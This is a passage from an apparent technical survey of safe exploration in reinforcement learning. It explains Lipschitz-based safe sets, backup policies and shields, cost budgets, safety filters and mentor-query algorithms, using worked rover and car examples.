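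SafeMDP's safety guarantee depends on a correct Lipschitz constant $L$. Suppose that the pit at state 4, one unit beyond state 3, is a sand trap with a firmness of −1. Firmness then falls by 2.2 between the two states, more than four times what $L=0.5$ allows. From a lower bound of 1.0 at state 3, the algorithm computes a lower bound of $1.0-0.5=0.5$ at state 4 and certifies the pit as safe. If the map shows that the pit has no exit, SafeMDP still excludes it because it fails the test for a way back. But if the map treats the ground as flat, as in the Mars tests, it includes a route from 4 back to 3, so the rover drives in and cannot get out.

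The correct constant, $L=2.2$, prevents this but also keeps the rover from ever leaving its seed, because even perfect knowledge of state 0 guarantees only $1.5-2.2=-0.7$ at state 1. The theorem still holds, because the region it guarantees will be explored contains only one state.

The rover cannot find the right constant from its own readings, either. Between states 0 and 3, firmness never changes by more than 0.2 per unit, so a designer who chose 0.5 would think it cautious. But data from inside the safe region cannot reveal a steep edge outside it. Turchetta and colleagues consider the constant hard to estimate for an unknown function, while Murali and colleagues argue that designers can estimate it more intuitively than the roughness bound $B$. Murali and colleagues also used the same value, 0.08, on the Mars terrain as on a random grid. This value allows the tangent of the slope to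 change by at most 0.08 from one cell to the next, but going from 20 to 30 degrees changes the tangent by 0.21.

Most experiments with Gaussian processes don't use the Lipschitz constant to decide what is safe. They certify a state if its own lower bound is above the threshold. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* recommends working from the Gaussian process alone, because the Lipschitz constant is another critical parameter for the designer to set. The assumption that safety doesn't change abruptly between nearby states then rests entirely on the kernel. Suppose the rover takes one accurate reading at each of the states 0 to 3. With the kernel used above, the Gaussian process predicts a firmness of 1.08 at state 4, the sand trap, with a standard deviation of 0.32. Three standard deviations below the mean is 0.12, so the rover certifies the sand trap even with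 the cautious margin. The true value is more than six standard deviations below the prediction, an outcome to which the model assigns almost no probability.

The kernel's length scale, the distance over which correlations fade, matters as much as $L$ did. After the single reading at state 0, the kernel gives state 1 a lower bound of −0.12, which is too low to certify it. Doubling the length scale raises that bound to 0.66. Data from outside the safe region can help in choosing the length scale. For GoOSE's Mars tests, the researchers fitted the kernel to 1,000 noisy height readings from random places on each map. In a real mission, such readings could come from satellite images. A few of them may fall on cliffs that the rover could never measure safely.

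Even when all their assumptions hold, these methods never find safe ground that is cut off from the seed. Suppose a rich research site lies at position 7, with a firmness of 1.3, and the ground before it has a firmness of 0.4 at position 3, −0.1 at 4, 0.3 at 5 and 0.8 at 6. To certify position 5 from position 3, the rover would need a lower bound of at least 1.0 on the firmness at position 3. That bound would also guarantee a firmness of at least 0.5 at position 4, but the firmness there is −0.1, which is too soft. If the constant is right, every state within range of a certificate is safe, so no certificate on the line can extend past an unsafe state.

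The rover can stop at a gap even if the gap is safe. If position 4 had a firmness of 0.3, the whole road would be safe, but the rover would still stop at position 3, because a bound of 0.4 there guarantees safety only within 0.8 units and the next position is a full unit away. Measuring more often would not help, since the bound cannot rise above the true value. Adding the far site to the seed would not help either, because SafeMDP and GoOSE require that the rover can drive between any two seed states without leaving the seed. The designers could meet that condition only if they already knew the road was safe.

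## Exploring with a backup policy when the dynamics are unknown

The algorithms that expand a safe region from a seed require knowledge of where each action leads. An agent driving a car with worn brakes or controlling a robot on an unfamiliar floor does not have that knowledge, so it has to learn what its actions do while relying on them to stay safe.

### Safe now and safe for ever

Suppose a car drives straight towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². A car with speed $v$ and braking rate $b$ needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, which here is 25 metres. If the wall is 10 metres away, the car satisfies the constraint because it has not hit anything, but it will hit the wall at about 15 m/s even if it brakes at once.

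The agent therefore needs an invariant set, meaning a set of states that some policy never leaves, as well as a list of states that satisfy the constraint. The states at least $v^2/(2b)$ metres from the wall form such a set, because full braking reduces the distance to the wall and the stopping distance by the same amount.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* builds the agent's ignorance into the definition. Let $\hat f(x,u)$ be the set of all states to which action $u$ might lead from state $x$, as far as the agent knows, and let $h(x)\le 0$ mean that $x$ satisfies the constraint. A set $Z$ of state-action pairs is a feasible zone if every pair $(x,u)$ in it satisfies

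$$h(x)\le 0\quad\text{and}\quad \hat f(x,u)\subseteq\{x':\ (x',u')\in Z\ \text{for some } u'\}.$$

Wherever an action in the zone leads, the agent must have another action available there that is also in the zone. The definition uses state-action pairs because one action can be allowed in a state where another is not. With 25 metres left, for example, the car's zone includes full braking but not coasting. The union of two feasible zones is also a feasible zone, so there is always a largest one.

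The largest zone depends on what the agent knows. If the car knows only that its brakes deliver between 6 and 9 m/s², it has to plan for 6 and keep 33.3 metres from the wall at 20 m/s. Braking tests on an open road might narrow this range to between 7.5 and 8.5 m/s². The car then needs only 26.7 metres, so it may drive in places that were off limits before, even though its brakes have not changed.

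A feasible zone protects the agent from harm but not from getting stuck. If the floor of the rover's pit is firm and the constraint requires only firm ground, then staying in state 4 is a feasible zone by itself. Under Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety, which requires a way home, the rover would have to stay out of the pit.

### When the backup policy takes over

Computing the whole safe zone is often too hard, but an agent can check at each step whether it still has one way to stay safe. To do this, it needs a backup policy and a region in which that policy is certain to keep it safe.

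1. The learning policy proposes an action.
2. The agent predicts where the action would lead under every plausible model of its dynamics.
3. From each of those states, it simulates the backup policy.
4. If every simulated path satisfies the constraint and ends in the backup's region, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy.

The argument for safety goes step by step. Before taking a proposed action, the agent verifies that the backup policy works from wherever the action leads. If the next proposal fails this test, the agent can still follow the backup policy it verified one step earlier.

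Suppose that the car decides every 0.1 seconds, plans for a braking rate of 6 m/s² and is 36 metres from the wall. Coasting for one step would leave 34 metres, which is more than the 33.3 it needs to stop, so the car may coast. Another step would leave 32, so the backup policy brakes. With its true rate of 8 m/s², the car stops 9 metres short of the wall, and measuring the stop narrows the range of plausible rates. But if the true rate were 5 m/s², outside the range, the car would need 40 metres and would hit the wall at nearly 8 m/s. The rule can therefore fail when the set of plausible models doesn't include the true one.

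Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe exploration for reinforcement learning*, introduced a backup policy that leads a system from a critical state back to a safe one, and a safety function that rates how safe each state is. They tested the method on a simplified simulation of a gas turbine. A related patent, *Method for the computer-assisted exploration of states of a technical system*, describes forbidden actions as those that lead to damage with some probability, either directly or after further actions. Because this definition includes damage after further actions, it rules out speeding up near the wall.

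### Letting the backup improve

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, objected that earlier methods relied on backup policies that were safe everywhere, and that it was unclear how to find such policies. Their method starts with a policy that works only in a small region and enlarges that region as the agent learns.

They define safety as stability, meaning that the system must always be able to return to a goal state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. A policy's region of attraction is a set of states from which the system, under that policy, eventually reaches the goal without leaving the set. To find one, they use a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, like height in a bowl. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x)\le c$ except the goal, the system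 can never leave that set of states.

The agent has a rough model of the dynamics and learns the model's errors with a Gaussian process. Let $u_n(x,\pi(x))$ be the upper confidence bound on the height after the next step. The agent cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks a grid on which no state is further than $\tau$ from a grid point, and it requires

$$u_n(x,\pi(x))<v(x)-L_{\Delta v}\,\tau .$$

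The constant $L_{\Delta v}$ limits how fast the change in height can vary between neighbouring states, so the extra margin covers the states between the grid points.

In a one-dimensional example without this margin, the goal is $x=0$, the height is $|x|$, and the model predicts that the policy moves the system from $x$ to $0.8x$, with an error of at most $0.1x^2$. The height is certain to fall if $0.8|x|+0.1x^2<|x|$, which holds for $0<|x|<2$. If more data halve the error, it holds for $0<|x|<4$. While the region is $|x|<2$, an agent at $x=1$ may try any action whose plausible results all stay in that region, even one that moves it away from the goal, because the current policy can then bring it back.

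Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimated region of attraction lies inside the true one and no measurement takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements, the agent has also explored everything it could certify with accuracy $\varepsilon$ from its starting set. Both guarantees require a Lyapunov function, limits on how fast the dynamics and the policy can change, a bound on the roughness of the model's errors, and an initial policy that is stable near the goal.

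The exploration result also assumes that the agent can reach the most uncertain pair in the region, which it always tries to measure. This assumption matters when some states are unreachable, because the agent could keep trying to reach a state that it can never enter, much as UCRL2 keeps looking for state 5. The researchers acknowledge that unreachable states limit any safe exploration scheme in practice.

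In a 2017 simulation, a neural network learned to balance a pendulum with too little torque to recover from large angles. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction. The region of attraction grew over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. As in the SafeMDP tests, the experiment used a fixed confidence margin narrower than the theoretical one, so the stated probability applied to each state separately and not to the whole run. The practical algorithm is also not guaranteed to explore everything it could.

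### Enlarging the region with a better escape route

A better backup policy can also enlarge the region, even without more data about the dynamics. For example, at 20 m/s, a car whose backup policy can only brake needs 25 metres to avoid a parked truck. With the same physics, a car whose policy can also move it 2 metres sideways, at up to 8 m/s², needs about 14 metres.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Rabiee and Safari, 2025) introduced RLBUS (Reinforcement Learning Backup Shield), an algorithm that uses backup policies. Engineers supply the exact dynamics and one or more small backup sets, each with a backup policy that keeps the system inside it. RLBUS certifies a state if at least one backup policy, simulated from that state for a fixed time, stays within the constraint and ends in its backup set. It also trains a neural network as a further backup policy to certify more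 states.

The network may be useless at first, but the engineers' own backups still protect the system. Near a backup set, the engineers' controller gradually takes over from the network, and inside the set the controller has full control. Elsewhere, the network's path counts only if the simulation shows that it works, so a bad network adds few or no certified states.

The filter also avoids abrupt switching. Let $h(x)$ now be a smooth lower estimate of the best safety margin that any backup policy achieves from $x$. Among the controls that satisfy

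$$\dot h(x)+\alpha\,\big(h(x)-\epsilon\big)\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes, the filter picks the one closest to what the learning policy wants. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it approaches $\epsilon$. Since the simulation checks the constraint only at intervals, $\epsilon$ has to cover what can happen in between. With checks every 0.1 seconds, a state that changes by at most 3 units per second, and a constraint value that changes by at most 0.5 per unit, it must be at least $\tfrac12\times0.1\times3\times0.5=0.075$. When no control qualifies, or the margin is too small, a backup policy takes over completely.

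Rabiee and Safari proved that a system that starts in a certified state satisfies the constraint at all times. The guarantee is not probabilistic because the agent knows the dynamics and only has to compute which states it can recover from. The theorem assumes continuous control, so a real controller has to update often enough for the guarantee to hold.

The test used a simulated pendulum whose best position, tilted by 0.8 radians, lay outside the region that two hand-designed backup policies could certify. A standard learner without a filter broke the constraint repeatedly. With a filter that used only the two backups, the learner never broke the constraint, but it could not reach the best position. RLBUS enlarged the region over 100 episodes until it contained that position, also without breaking the constraint, and earned more reward. The pendulum has only two state variables, so it is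 a small test of a method that has to simulate every backup policy at every step.

### A budget instead of a prohibition

Many tasks tolerate some harm, such as wear or an occasional light collision. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, therefore set a budget $d$ on the expected discounted cost of each episode. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy, which may come from a simulator or from old data. During an episode, it lets the learning policy act as long as

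$$\sum_{\tau<t}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau)+\gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The sum is the cost so far, and $Q_n(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the cautious policy afterwards. Suppose the budget is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the agent has used 4 after 50 steps. If the proposed action has a pessimistic future cost of 8, the total is $4+0.605\times 8\approx 8.8$, so the agent may take it. If the future cost is 12, the total is 11.3, and the cautious policy takes over.

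Finding the worst plausible model at each step would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses its average model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain. As the agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and the agent switches to the cautious policy less often. The proof requires a very large multiplier on the uncertainty, about 5,900 with $\gamma=0.99$, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a confidence factor of 2 and costs of at most 1. A model uncertainty of 0.001 then adds nearly 6 to the cost of a single step.

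Wendl and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost of every episode stays within the budget. This does not rule out disasters. Ignoring discounting, if a crash has a cost of 100 and the budget is 1, a policy that crashes in one episode out of 100 is acceptable, and the chance of at least one crash in 500 such episodes is 99%.

The proof assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy is no more costly than the best policy that stays within the budget. This is a strong assumption, because the cautious policy has to take over in unfamiliar states that the learning policy has led the agent into, and a policy trained in a simulator may never have encountered them. The designer must also know limits on how rough the dynamics, rewards and costs can be.

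SOOPER trains the learning policy inside its model. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would earn from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the takeover if it can safely earn more. The regret is at most of order

$$\Gamma_N^{7/2}\log(N)\,\sqrt N$$

after $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma_N$ measures how much the agent can still learn about the dynamics. The bound is useful only if $\Gamma_N$ grows very slowly: at a growth rate of $N^{1/7}$, the product already exceeds $N$.

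In simulated tests in 2026, Wendl and colleagues started from policies trained under the wrong dynamics and continued learning under the right ones. SOOPER stayed within its budget on all five tasks, and none of the other methods that stayed within budget clearly outperformed it. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, it roughly doubled the reward of the cautious policy and kept the average cost within budget in five runs. The versions tested estimate uncertainty from the disagreement within a group of neural networks. This estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, so the experiments support the design more than the theorem.

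SOOPER also needs a reset at the start of each episode. Wendl and colleagues say the 2017 method of Berkenkamp and colleagues needs one at every step. They leave open how to learn from a single run without resets and how to satisfy constraints that must hold with high probability in particular states.

### Where safe expansion stops

Exploring a larger feasible zone gives the agent more data, which may let it expand the zone further. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* studies where this process ends. Its algorithm, SEE (safe equilibrium exploration), starts with an uncertain model that gives a set of possible outcomes for every state-action pair. It then alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from that zone to remove outcomes from the model. At equilibrium, neither the zone nor the model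 changes.

Like SafeMDP, SEE uses a Lipschitz constant $L$ to infer what lies outside the zone, but here $L$ limits how far apart the results of two state-action pairs can be per unit of distance between the pairs. Suppose a cart must not go past position 5, and a push at position 3 took it to position 4. With $L=1$, the same push at position 4 takes the cart somewhere between 3 and 5, so this state-action pair can join the zone if the cart has a safe action at each of those positions. With $L=1.5$, the push might take the cart to 5.5, so the pair must stay out.

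If the initial model includes the true dynamics and $L$ is at least the true constant, the agent never breaks the constraint, the zone never shrinks, and with finitely many states and actions the process ends after finitely many rounds. The final zone may still be smaller than the one that an agent with perfect knowledge would use. The paper's simulations measured the difference:

| Task | Setting | Share of the true largest zone |
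|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a cart pushed along a line) | correct constant, $L=1.73$ | 100% |
| Double integrator | $L=1.90$ | 100% |
| Double integrator | $L=2.00$ | 1% |
| Double integrator | correct constant, no area with known dynamics | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | default settings | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | default settings | 96% |

Overestimating the constant by 16% stopped exploration almost at the start. The researchers suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the results are reasonable, but never below the true value. As with SafeMDP, the agent may not be able to tell from its own data that the value is too low.

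Even with the right constant, removing every impossible outcome is NP-hard, so SEE removes only those that a simpler test rules out. The pendulum's grid has 3,087 state-action pairs with up to 29 outcomes each, and the worst-case bound for the simpler test is of order $10^{14}$ operations. The impossible outcomes that remain may be one reason the pendulum's zone stopped at 52%.

SEE also assumes that the agent can start in any state, and so can measure every pair in its zone. A rover that runs once, from one landing site, may be unable to reach parts of a safe zone, so its model would remain uncertain there.

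A designer can also choose not to expand the safe set. *Safe-support Q-learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) assumes a data-collection policy that never leaves the safe set and covers enough of it. The agent learns which actions are valuable from that policy's experience, and a penalty keeps its estimates close to the policy. The policy does not have to be good at the task. The agent never visits an unsafe state during training, but only because the data-collection policy is assumed to be safe.

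| Work | What the guarantee covers | Probability | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | every step stays in a region with a way back to the goal | at least $1-\delta$ for the whole run | rough model, locally stable policy, Lyapunov function, roughness limits |
| Rabiee and Safari | every moment satisfies the constraint | certain | exact dynamics, backup sets with controllers |
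| Wendl and colleagues | expected cost of every episode is within budget | at least $1-\delta$ for all episodes | cautious policy, roughness limits |
| *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* | every step satisfies the constraint | certain | set of outcomes that includes the true one, constant $L$, non-empty first zone |
| Lim and colleagues | no visits to unsafe states in training | assumed | policy that explores the safe set without leaving it |

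Guarantees that hold with certainty depend on bounded uncertainty. SOOPER's proof assumes normally distributed noise, which gives every move a tiny chance of ending anywhere, including in a forbidden state, so no set of states is invariant with certainty. A designer then has to accept a small probability of violations or a budget for them.

### Whether a safety filter costs performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter that overrides the agent's actions need not make the agent worse at its task. Their filter is perfect, meaning that it replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest invariant safe set.

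They treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent can propose any action, and the environment responds to the filtered action. The filter leaves every safe action available and replaces each unsafe one with a safe one, so the best return in the filtered environment equals the best return of any safe policy in the original. If an ordinary learning algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered environment, that policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy, as long as the same filter stays on after training. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, filtered agents had no violations in training and ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered ones.

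The theorem requires the largest invariant set, which an agent still learning its dynamics does not have. Suppose the car's filter always assumes braking of 6 m/s², and a loading bay is worth reaching only at 20 m/s and 28 metres from the wall. The true limit at that speed is 25 metres, so a perfect filter would allow this, but the car's filter requires 33.3 metres. However long it trains, the agent can only find the best policy this filter permits. Rabiee and Safari's pendulum was limited in the same way when it had only its two original backup policies.

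Updating the filter helps only if the agent collects the right data. A hard braking test on an open road would show that the bay is safe, but the test earns no reward, so an agent that maximizes only reward has no reason to run it. Wendl and colleagues argue that, in safe learning generally, an agent that balances exploration and reward only among the policies it already considers safe may never find the best one. SOOPER therefore gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where its model is uncertain, even if the model predicts little reward there. One part of the bonus is discounted more slowly than the reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, its weight at step 200 is 0.37, compared with 0.13 for the reward.

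The bonus works for the car because its brakes behave the same on the open road as near the wall. If the road in front of the wall were icy, the agent would learn little about it from tests elsewhere, and would have to brake on the ice to find out how far the car slides.

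## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

An agent that has never braked on ice could ask a driver who has. If it can ask, it needs neither a safe seed nor a backup policy, and the Heaven or Hell argument no longer applies. An agent that asked at every step and copied the answers would do as well as its mentor, but it would never learn to act alone. Researchers therefore look for agents that ask rarely, and do so before a risky move rather than after getting stuck.

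### Roll-outs on request

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) lets the agent describe a policy and request a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs from the agent's current state. The agent learns from the record without taking the risk itself. The rover in state 3, for example, could ask engineers on Earth to drive a copy of it into state 4 and try every move there. The engineers would lose the copy, but the rover would know to stay on the loop.

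The algorithm requests roll-outs only when needed. In a large class of multichain MDPs, its "active regret" is of order $\sqrt T$, and the requested roll-outs contain only about $\log T$ transitions in total. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than R-max and UCRL.

The constants depend on how much harm an irreversible action can do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, as a result, both the regret bound and the number of roll-outs become linear in $T$ in the worst case. The regret bound also grows in proportion to the number of states.

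The helper does not need to know what the rover should do, but someone has to be able to run, without serious harm, any policy the rover describes. A simulator accurate enough for that could probably have trained the rover before launch.

### Handing over single steps

In Kosoy (2019), *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the agent can hand over a single step to an advisor. The advisor picks the action, and the agent sees what it was and where it led. The agent starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis gives the transition probabilities and also how likely the advisor is to take each action in each state. Kosoy requires the advisor to be "$\epsilon$-sane", which means that in every state:

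- it never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still available, and
- it takes a long-run optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$.

The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling that draws a new hypothesis at regular intervals and discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action in that state. If so, the action must be safe, since a sane advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor.

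Suppose again that state 4 is either the pit or a rich deposit, and the rover considers both equally likely. If it is a deposit, the advisor in state 3 drives there 10% of the time and otherwise goes to 0. If it is the pit, the advisor always goes to 0. Whenever the rover draws the deposit hypothesis, it wants to enter state 4, but the advisor would never do so if it were the pit, so the rover delegates. If the advisor then drives to 4, the rover reaches the deposit and rules out the pit. Each time the advisor goes to 0, the deposit becomes less likely. With $\eta=5\%$, the rover discards the deposit hypothesis after 28 such answers and stops asking about that move. If there was a deposit, the rover misses it this way with probability $0.9^{28}$, about 5%.

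The advisor must never make a fatal mistake, but it can be mediocre otherwise. If it turned back from state 1 to 0 nine times out of ten, the rover would still learn that driving on to 2 is safe, and could then drive the full loop every time. Kosoy therefore measures regret against the optimal policy rather than the advisor. For a discount factor $\gamma$ that the designer fixes in advance, the regret is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations is of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. At $\gamma=0.9999$, when the agent looks about 10,000 steps ahead, that means on the order of 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations.

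Those figures leave out a factor that grows as $N^{3/2}$. With 100 hypotheses, two actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and a value of 1 for a quantity close to the bias span, the worst-case regret bound drops below the total reward at stake only when the agent looks more than $10^{14}$ steps ahead. This calculation also omits an unspecified constant. The deposit example suggests that the actual regret is often far lower.

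### Assuming the worst

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe an agent that considers a countable set of world-models and assumes only that the true one is in the set. The models may depend on the whole history, so the environment need not be an MDP.

1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the most likely ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief.
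2. It finds the policy whose value in the worst of these models is highest. That value is the pessimistic value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to its beliefs, and computes what following that mentor would be worth in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

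Cohen and Hutter proved that, with probability one, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes up to at least the mentor's and the probability of asking goes to zero. Both values count from wherever the agent stands, so an agent in the pit would satisfy this too. Its safety depends on a separate theorem about events that have never happened before. If $E$ is such an event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

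$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world-model, and $c_E$ is the relative prior weight of an imaginary world-model that matches the true one until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever.

Like the proof about asymptotically optimal agents, this one uses an imaginary world, but here that world deters the agent from causing $E$ instead of forcing it to explore. As long as $E$ has not happened, no data can distinguish the imaginary model from the true one, so its weight relative to the true model never falls. If $\beta$ is high enough, the imaginary model stays among those the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero. The agent then does something else or defers to the mentor.

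The designers do not have to describe $E$, or even be able to recognise it when it happens. They only need a model class rich enough to contain the imaginary model. However, the agent must be extremely pessimistic. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.001$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the mentor could act alone at first, which would raise the weight on the true model. At $w(\mu)=0.5$, the same guarantee would require $1-\beta$ to be one in 200,000.

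Pessimism also prevents good events that have no precedent. Entering a deposit for the first time is as unprecedented as entering a pit, so a sufficiently pessimistic rover would probably never do so unless the mentor went first. Once the mentor has driven through the hot state 2 and cracked the camera, that event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer applies to a repeat. The agent doesn't simply imitate the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, worth 1, and tails, worth 1/2, and the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. There are no finite-time bounds, and the computation is tractable only for very simple sets of models.

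### The chance of surviving each round

To avoid computing beliefs over whole world-models, Plaut and colleagues describe only the danger of each step. In round $t$ the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either picks an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all $T$ rounds is the product of the payoffs, so the regret is

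$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Low average regret is not enough under this objective. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a 1% risk of catastrophe, has an average payoff of 0.99999 but survives with probability 0.00004. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to go to zero as $T$ grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because surviving a round does not reveal how risky its action was.

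An answer about one input has to carry over to others, or the agent would have to ask about each one. Plaut and colleagues call their assumption local generalization. For all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

If the agent at $x$ does what the mentor would do at $x'$, the loss is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

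Even so, an agent that asks less and less often almost surely fails in the worst case. The proof divides the inputs from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other is slightly risky in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so the payoffs change gradually and satisfy the assumption. The safe action is chosen independently for each section, so the mentor's answer in one section gives the agent no information about the others.

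Suppose there are a million rounds with random inputs, $L=1$, 1,000 questions and 10,000 sections. The agent never asks a question in at least 90% of the sections and can only guess there, so it is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each mistake carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive. For this to happen, the number of sections has to lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each, and with a million, even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability about 0.78.

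The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class with finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the policies in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Policies with a single threshold, such as "brake above 20 m/s", have a VC dimension of 1. The inputs must also be smooth, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. Without smoothness, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes an adversary can force and is infinite for threshold policies on an interval.

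Under these assumptions, the regret of their algorithm goes to zero as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the number of features that describe an input. The number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and a single attempt, while asking its mentor less and less often.

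### When the agent asks

The later paper by Plaut and colleagues, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, gives such an algorithm. The MDP may be multichain, the state space may be infinite, and nobody resets the agent. Local generalization now applies to the moves themselves:

$$\sup_X\big|P(X\mid s,\pi^m(s))-P(X\mid s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert ,$$

where $P(X\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads into the set of states $X$. The agent knows neither $L$ nor the rewards.

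The agent runs a default learner, which predicts the mentor's action and trains on the mentor's answers to questions asked at random times. The agent separately records the states in which it asked because they were unfamiliar, along with the mentor's answers. At each step it finds the nearest recorded state where the mentor took the action that the default learner now proposes. If no such state exists, or it is more than $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks the mentor, does what the mentor says and adds the state and answer to the record. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

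Suppose the rover has to cross 100 slopes, each with a random steepness between 0 and 1. It can drive straight or zigzag. The mentor drives straight below 0.6 and zigzags above. The wrong choice at steepness $x$ sends the rover into a pit with probability $|x-0.6|$, so $L=1$. For 100 steps and one feature, the algorithm sets $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Steepness | Proposed | Nearest record with that answer | What the rover does |
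|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | straight | none | asks, hears "straight" |
| 0.27 | straight | 0.20 | drives straight |
| 0.45 | straight | 0.20 | asks, hears "straight" |
| 0.52 | zigzag | none | asks, hears "straight" |
| 0.64 | straight | 0.52 | asks, hears "zigzag" |
| 0.61 | straight | 0.52 | drives straight, a mistake |
| 0.68 | zigzag | 0.64 | zigzags |

At 0.52 the rover has a record from 0.45, only 0.07 away, but the mentor's answer there was "straight", which is no evidence that zigzagging is safe. At 0.61 the rule allows a mistake that carries a 1% risk of falling. The rule never allows a risk above $L\varepsilon$, here 10%, because the mentor took the same action in a state within $\varepsilon$ of the current one.

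The record also limits how many questions the rover asks. When the default learner proposes what the mentor would say, the rover asks only if it is more than 0.1 from every state where the mentor has already given that answer. This allows at most six such questions about driving straight and four about zigzagging. The rover can ask more when the proposal is wrong, and it asks at random on 32% of its steps to train the default learner.

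### Three reductions

The proof carries a guarantee from an easy setting to harder ones in three stages.

1. **From constant answers to a few.** In the easy setting the learner hears the mentor's action after every step, and no mistake has lasting effects. With VC dimension $d$, the learner then makes on the order of $d\log T+1/\sigma$ mistakes. If it hears only about $k$ answers, at random moments, the number of mistakes is at most about $T/k$ times as large.
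2. **From mistakes to catastrophes.** The distance rule caps the danger of each mistake at $L\varepsilon$. The total extra risk of catastrophe is therefore at most $L\varepsilon$ times the number of mistakes.
3. **From catastrophes to reward.** If the total extra risk is at most $R$ for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, the reward lost in the MDP is at most $(T+1)R$.

The last stage requires no change to the algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. State-based regret is the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would be in, and action-based regret is the loss from choosing worse actions in the agent's own states. The agent never sees payoffs, so its guarantee covers all suitable payoff functions at once. The proof can therefore use payoffs that represent the chance of moving into any given set of states, and show that the agent's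 states stay distributed much like the mentor's. Any remaining difference lowers the payoff by at most 1 per step, which gives the factor of about $T$.

The two settings $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ balance the costs. The regret is then of order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\Big(d\log T+\frac1\sigma\Big),$$

and the number of questions grows with the same power of $T$. It also contains the $n$th power of the largest distance between states that the agent meets. Compared with the 2024 algorithm, the agent asks less and takes more risk. With one feature, questions grow as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{5/6}$, while the extra risk of catastrophe shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ instead of $T^{-1/3}$.

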